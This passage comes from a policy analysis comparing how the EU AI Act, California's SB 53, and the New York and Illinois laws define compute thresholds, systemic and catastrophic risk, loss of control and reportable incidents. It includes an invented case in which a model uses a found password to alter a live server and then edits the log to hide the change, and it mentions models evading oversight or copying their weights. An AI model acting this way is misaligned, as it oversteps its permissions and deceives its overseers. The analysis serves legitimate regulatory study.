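| EU, 10^23 FLOP | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Companies, national authorities and researchers, through consultations |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The scientific panel can send alerts about individual models |
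| California, 10^26 operations and $500 million | The legislature | The Department of Technology, every year from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, 10^26 operations and $500 million | The legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every year from 2028 |

The EU's system is the most flexible because the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators as technology changes. It could therefore make the test depend less on compute. The 10^23 figure is the easiest to change because it appears only in the guidelines, which are not legally binding.

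California considered giving officials similar powers. SB 1047 would have let a state body set the compute figure from 2027, and an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power from SB 53 in September 2025 and instead asked the Department of Technology for annual recommendations. This fell short of the advice of the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. In their June 2025 report, they urged policymakers to make sure they could update the numbers and also "change the metrics altogether".

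The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets both thresholds, 10^26 and $500 million, in the statute. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, but a regulation cannot normally override a statute. Illinois wrote the same figures into its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If California changes its definition, New York and Illinois will have to change theirs separately or the definitions will differ.

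California's review is still stronger than the one-time report the EU ordered on its ownership threshold, because it happens every year and the law lists what the department must consider, including how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria and poorly on the third, since outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's figures or make their own estimates.

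The department must also take account of thresholds in international standards and align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation that suits the purposes of SB 53. It may find little it can use in either source. A figure that the NSA's director sets for a voluntary scheme may not count as federal law or regulation. In Europe, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to start work on standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

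## How do laws define the harms and incidents that AI safety rules address?

Compute thresholds determine which developers have duties, while terms such as "systemic risk" and "critical safety incident" determine what those developers must look for and report. Nobody can apply these terms by counting operations, and the developer is usually the first to judge whether they apply.

### What each term counts

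The AI Act defines the EU's two terms in *Article 3* (European Commission). SB 53 defines California's two. New York and Illinois copied both of California's word for word, Illinois in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A fifth term, "safety incident", was in the law that New York passed in 2025 and rewrote before it took effect.

| Term | People | Money and property | Loss of control | Harm that has not happened |
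|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk (EU) | Foreseeable effects on health, safety or society, with no number | "Significant impact on the Union market" | Not in the definition | Counts |
| Serious incident (EU) | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property or the environment | Not in the definition | Does not count |
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in a single incident | One of three ways the harm can arise | Counts |
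| Critical safety incident (same states) | One death or injury from loss of control or tampering with the model's weights; otherwise, harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts only if someone dies or is hurt | Counts only if the model deceives its developer |
| Safety incident (New York, 2025 version) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Any unrequested autonomous behaviour that shows an increased risk | Counts |

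The EU's definition of "serious incident" requires the least harm. A single death is enough if the AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". The term also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the death could be a serious incident in the EU, but in California it would be a critical safety incident only if the developer had lost control of the model, someone had tampered with the weights, or the death was part of a much larger disaster.

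California's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes numerical thresholds but leaves questions open. If a model running without supervision defrauded two million people of $600 each, the $1.2 billion loss would exceed the damage threshold only if the frauds counted as "a single incident". A fall in share prices does not count as damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The version the Assembly was considering in July 2025 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, while the final law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

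The larger gap is that SB 53 does not specify how likely a disaster must be to count as a catastrophic risk. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but a one in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths may or may not be material. The law has each large developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has each company write its own criteria for an acceptable risk. ICAO likewise left each state to set its own acceptable level of safety, which more than 50 states did not know how to do. AI companies have had some practice, because most of the largest published safety frameworks before the laws required them.

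### Where "systemic risk" came from

"Systemic risk" was a term in financial regulation before it entered AI law. In 2009 the IMF, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements defined it for the G20. They meant the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the rest of the economy. The EU used a similar definition in 2010, when it set up the European Systemic Risk Board.

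In finance, the word "systemic" describes how harm spreads. One bank fails, so the banks that lent to it lose money and sell assets to raise cash. Prices fall, which weakens other banks, and companies that never dealt with the first bank cannot borrow. The Basel Committee identifies the most dangerous banks by their size, their links to other institutions, how hard they would be to replace, their cross-border business and their complexity.

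The EU took the term "systemic risk" beyond finance in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which makes very large online platforms assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections. By the time of the AI Act, the term had come to mean roughly "large harm to society". *Recital 110* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on a Future of Life Institute reference site, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors alongside effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

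Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on a model. The danger therefore comes from what a model can do, whereas in banking it came mainly from how institutions depend on one another. Chain reactions are central to the financial meaning, but the Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "compounding or cascading" effects among characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk but are not essential to it.

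The word "systemic" is borrowed from banking and can mislead readers who know it from there, and bank regulators' methods for measuring contagion don't carry over. The definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A danger might therefore stop being "systemic" once many cheaper models pose it too, although the public would be no safer. Legislators accepted this to keep the strictest duties for a few companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

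The Code also narrowed the term. Its final version requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts also included threats to fundamental rights, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category that companies consider only if they find such a risk. The drafters reasoned that companies building products on a model were better placed to deal with these threats. That is sensible, but a voluntary document now settles much of what a binding term covers in practice.

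### How "loss of control" reached the statutes

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 treated loss of control as something a model might make possible, and listed evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation as an example of a dangerous capability.

Two days later, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the UK. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and EU legislators put the same phrase into the AI Act's preamble. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in Seoul and extended the concern to a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. They referred to a capability or "propensity" to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

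The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The EU's Code of Practice, published that July, uses a broader definition, in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, so a loss lasting only an hour could qualify.

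The term "loss of control" reached California law by a shorter route. In June 2025, Governor Newsom's expert group listed it beside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 quotes the group. Legislators copied the phrase into the law's findings and its definition of a critical safety incident, but did not define it. The definition of catastrophic risk instead uses "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which is also undefined. Read literally, that phrase would include a model that refuses a user's order to do something dangerous.

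In less than two years, loss of control went from something a model might make possible to an event that a company must report within 15 days. California cannot mean what the international scientists meant, which was a loss with no path to regaining control, because a report would be of little use after that. State law must also include smaller and temporary losses, but it sets no minimum. Suppose that for ten minutes an AI agent ignores its operator's commands to stop, and it deletes a company's files. That could be loss of control under the Code, and perhaps in California too, but the Californian developer would not have to report it as a loss of control because nobody was hurt.

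The requirement of death or injury may be why legislators felt they could leave the term undefined. The requirement keeps doubtful cases out of the reports, but most of the cases it excludes would give a warning.

### A model that hides what it did

An invented case makes the definitions easier to compare. A developer has an unreleased model that exceeds every compute threshold. Staff ask it to fix a bug in a test copy of some software. The model finds a password, uses it to change a live server without permission, and then edits the server's log to hide the change. An engineer notices a week later, reverses the change and finds no damage.

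Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so they do not apply. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Editing the log seems to fit that description, but the definition has two further conditions.

The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Here the staff were testing whether the model could fix a bug, so the exception should not apply. If they had planted the password to see whether the model would misuse it, the developer would not have to report. The exception has a good purpose, since a company that had to report every test that elicited deception would have a reason to run fewer of them. However, it makes the duty to report depend on what the testers intended.

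The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An engineer could argue that a model that falsifies logs makes all the developer's monitoring less trustworthy, which raises every risk the monitoring is there to prevent. A colleague could answer that the model is no better at building weapons or attacking power grids than before. The law does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be an earlier model, the developer's previous estimate or a model that behaves perfectly. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has increased, and if it decides that it has not, the state may never hear of the case.

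The same questions would arise in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The answer would have been clearer under New York's original law. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) counts a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident, with no need for deception and no exception for tests. The event still had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the increase did not have to be material. The legislature dropped this broader definition when it replaced much of the text with California's.

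The case for dropping it is fairly strong, because an AI agent takes many steps that nobody specifically requested, and developers might have sent the state a stream of trivial reports to be safe. But the original version also covered the "escape" of a model's weights, which the replacement covers poorly. If the model in the example had copied itself to an outside computer and hurt nobody, California's provision on stolen or copied weights would not apply. The developer would have to report the escape only if it also involved deception that met the other conditions.

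The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a serious incident to lead to actual harm, so the example probably is not one unless the server held personal data and the change broke data protection law. It is also unclear whether the definition covers the example, because Article 3 defines a serious incident as the failure of an AI "system", while the duty here falls on the provider of a "model". Another doubt is that the model is not on the market, although the Code asks signatories to track incidents throughout a model's life.

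The Code adds its own category, the "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes a model copying its own weights. Signatories must report such a breach within five days. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Even if nobody was hurt, they would therefore have to report an escaped model and might have to report an unauthorised change to a live server. But the Act's definitions override the Code's glossary wherever they conflict, so a company could object that the Code has added a duty the law does not contain.

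| Text | Must the developer report the example? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Unclear | Whether hiding the change "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| New York, 2025 version | Probably | Whether it is evidence of any increased risk of critical harm |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Whether it broke a law protecting fundamental rights |
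| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | Whether it was a "serious" cybersecurity breach |

The Code does define a "near miss", as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies include data on near misses when they report a serious incident that seems connected to those near misses, so they don't report a near miss on its own. Aviation authorities, by contrast, count a truck on an empty runway as an incursion even though no collision occurs.

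Some information may reach officials in other ways. Large developers must send the three states regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months in California. Their safety frameworks must also cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer that took the example seriously would probably mention it in these summaries, though it writes them itself.

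Correcting the state definitions of harms and incidents will be harder than changing the compute threshold. California's annual review covers the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law from 2028, and Illinois's agency can do the same from 2029.

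### What international bodies have supplied

In May 2024 the OECD published shared definitions for AI incidents. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD also defined serious versions of both, and an "AI disaster" that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. The case of the model that edited its log would count as a hazard, but countries have no duty to make companies report it.

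The OECD's definition of a serious incident closely resembles the EU's, but the EU's wording came first. The phrase "serious and irreversible disruption" was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. That proposal also covered events that "might have led" to harm, but legislators later removed them. In its draft guidance on reporting by providers of high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) aims to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The guidance does not cover general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a separate reporting template for those models in November 2025, which follows the Code.

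The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news reports and labels them as incidents or hazards. One entry, OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), is about a bill and has a summary written by AI. Because the monitor counts entries like this, its totals are a poor guide to how often AI does harm.

Technical standards have influenced the law in small ways. The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is almost exactly the definition in a product safety guide from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. California law describes an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system". The word "engineered" comes from ISO and IEC's 2022 vocabulary of AI terms, by way of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

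But the two organisations' standards for managing AI define risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company could satisfy that definition by protecting itself while overlooking harm to the public. This is one reason the EU has not simply adopted those standards. The vocabulary also defines "controllability" as the property that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how a system functions. That would have been a reasonable starting point for defining "loss of control", but none of the laws uses it.

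European standards could have more legal weight, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but the standards were late. Partly for that reason, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. That proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). No harmonised standard defines loss of control or any other systemic risk from general-purpose models.

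### "Superintelligence", "precursors" and self-improvement

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would attach the heaviest penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for individuals, to the least settled terms. Sanders and Casar's summary of the September 2026 bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of artificial superintelligence. One covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "undermining" the US government.

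The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system need only match people, not surpass the best of them. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, how many tasks make a "broad range", or who would run the tests. Today's best models could arguably meet it already if the comparison is with an average person. The two legislators' own descriptions differ on whether a system must match or surpass people. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass" human intelligence.

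Supporters could reply that a ban has to apply before a dangerous system exists, so it must cover systems that fall short of the extreme. That is a good argument for a broad definition but a weak one for an unclear definition, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids.

The bill also covers "precursor" traits, which are signs that a system is close to superintelligence. The summary lists subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities, and a new federal agency would supervise their removal. But the statement that Gizmodo quotes describes a ban on systems with such capabilities. A developer who found one of these capabilities in testing would need to know whether to remove it or stop work altogether. The cyberattack example is also a problem because "unauthorised"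 describes the attacker's permission, not the software's abilities, and a model that can break into a client's network with consent can also do so without it.

Casar has since said that a narrower ban on "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress, the magazine Reason reported in November 2026. The phrase could cover an engineer who uses a model to write part of the code for its successor, a model that runs experiments for researchers to judge, or a model that designs and trains its successor unaided. AI companies already do the first routinely. The EU's Code lists the ability to "self-improve" and the ability to automate AI research as separate sources of risk. Neither is illegal, so the Code has not needed a precise boundary between them. A ban would need one, and the most likely test is how much people still decide, which is hard to measure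 from outside the company.

### The White House accord's control standards

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by the board, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December and set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before the standards they are to apply exist. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports that boards are to carry out reviews in January.

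To an auditor, a "control" is a procedure inside a company, such as requiring two people to approve a payment, but in "loss of control" the thing being controlled is the model. Unless the standards also set tests for the model itself, a company could follow every procedure and still have a model that nobody can reliably shut down. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against "unintended system access", which is close to what happened in the invented case, so the standards may cover some of this.

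Another open question is who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a stricter definition, but the question is fair. Illinois has partly answered it. From 2028, state law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

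Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding, but the accord's standards could gain legal force even if it does not. California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and to comply with it. Standards that six leading companies have agreed on would be an obvious candidate for these best practices. A company that wrote them into its framework and then broke them could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the cap given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.
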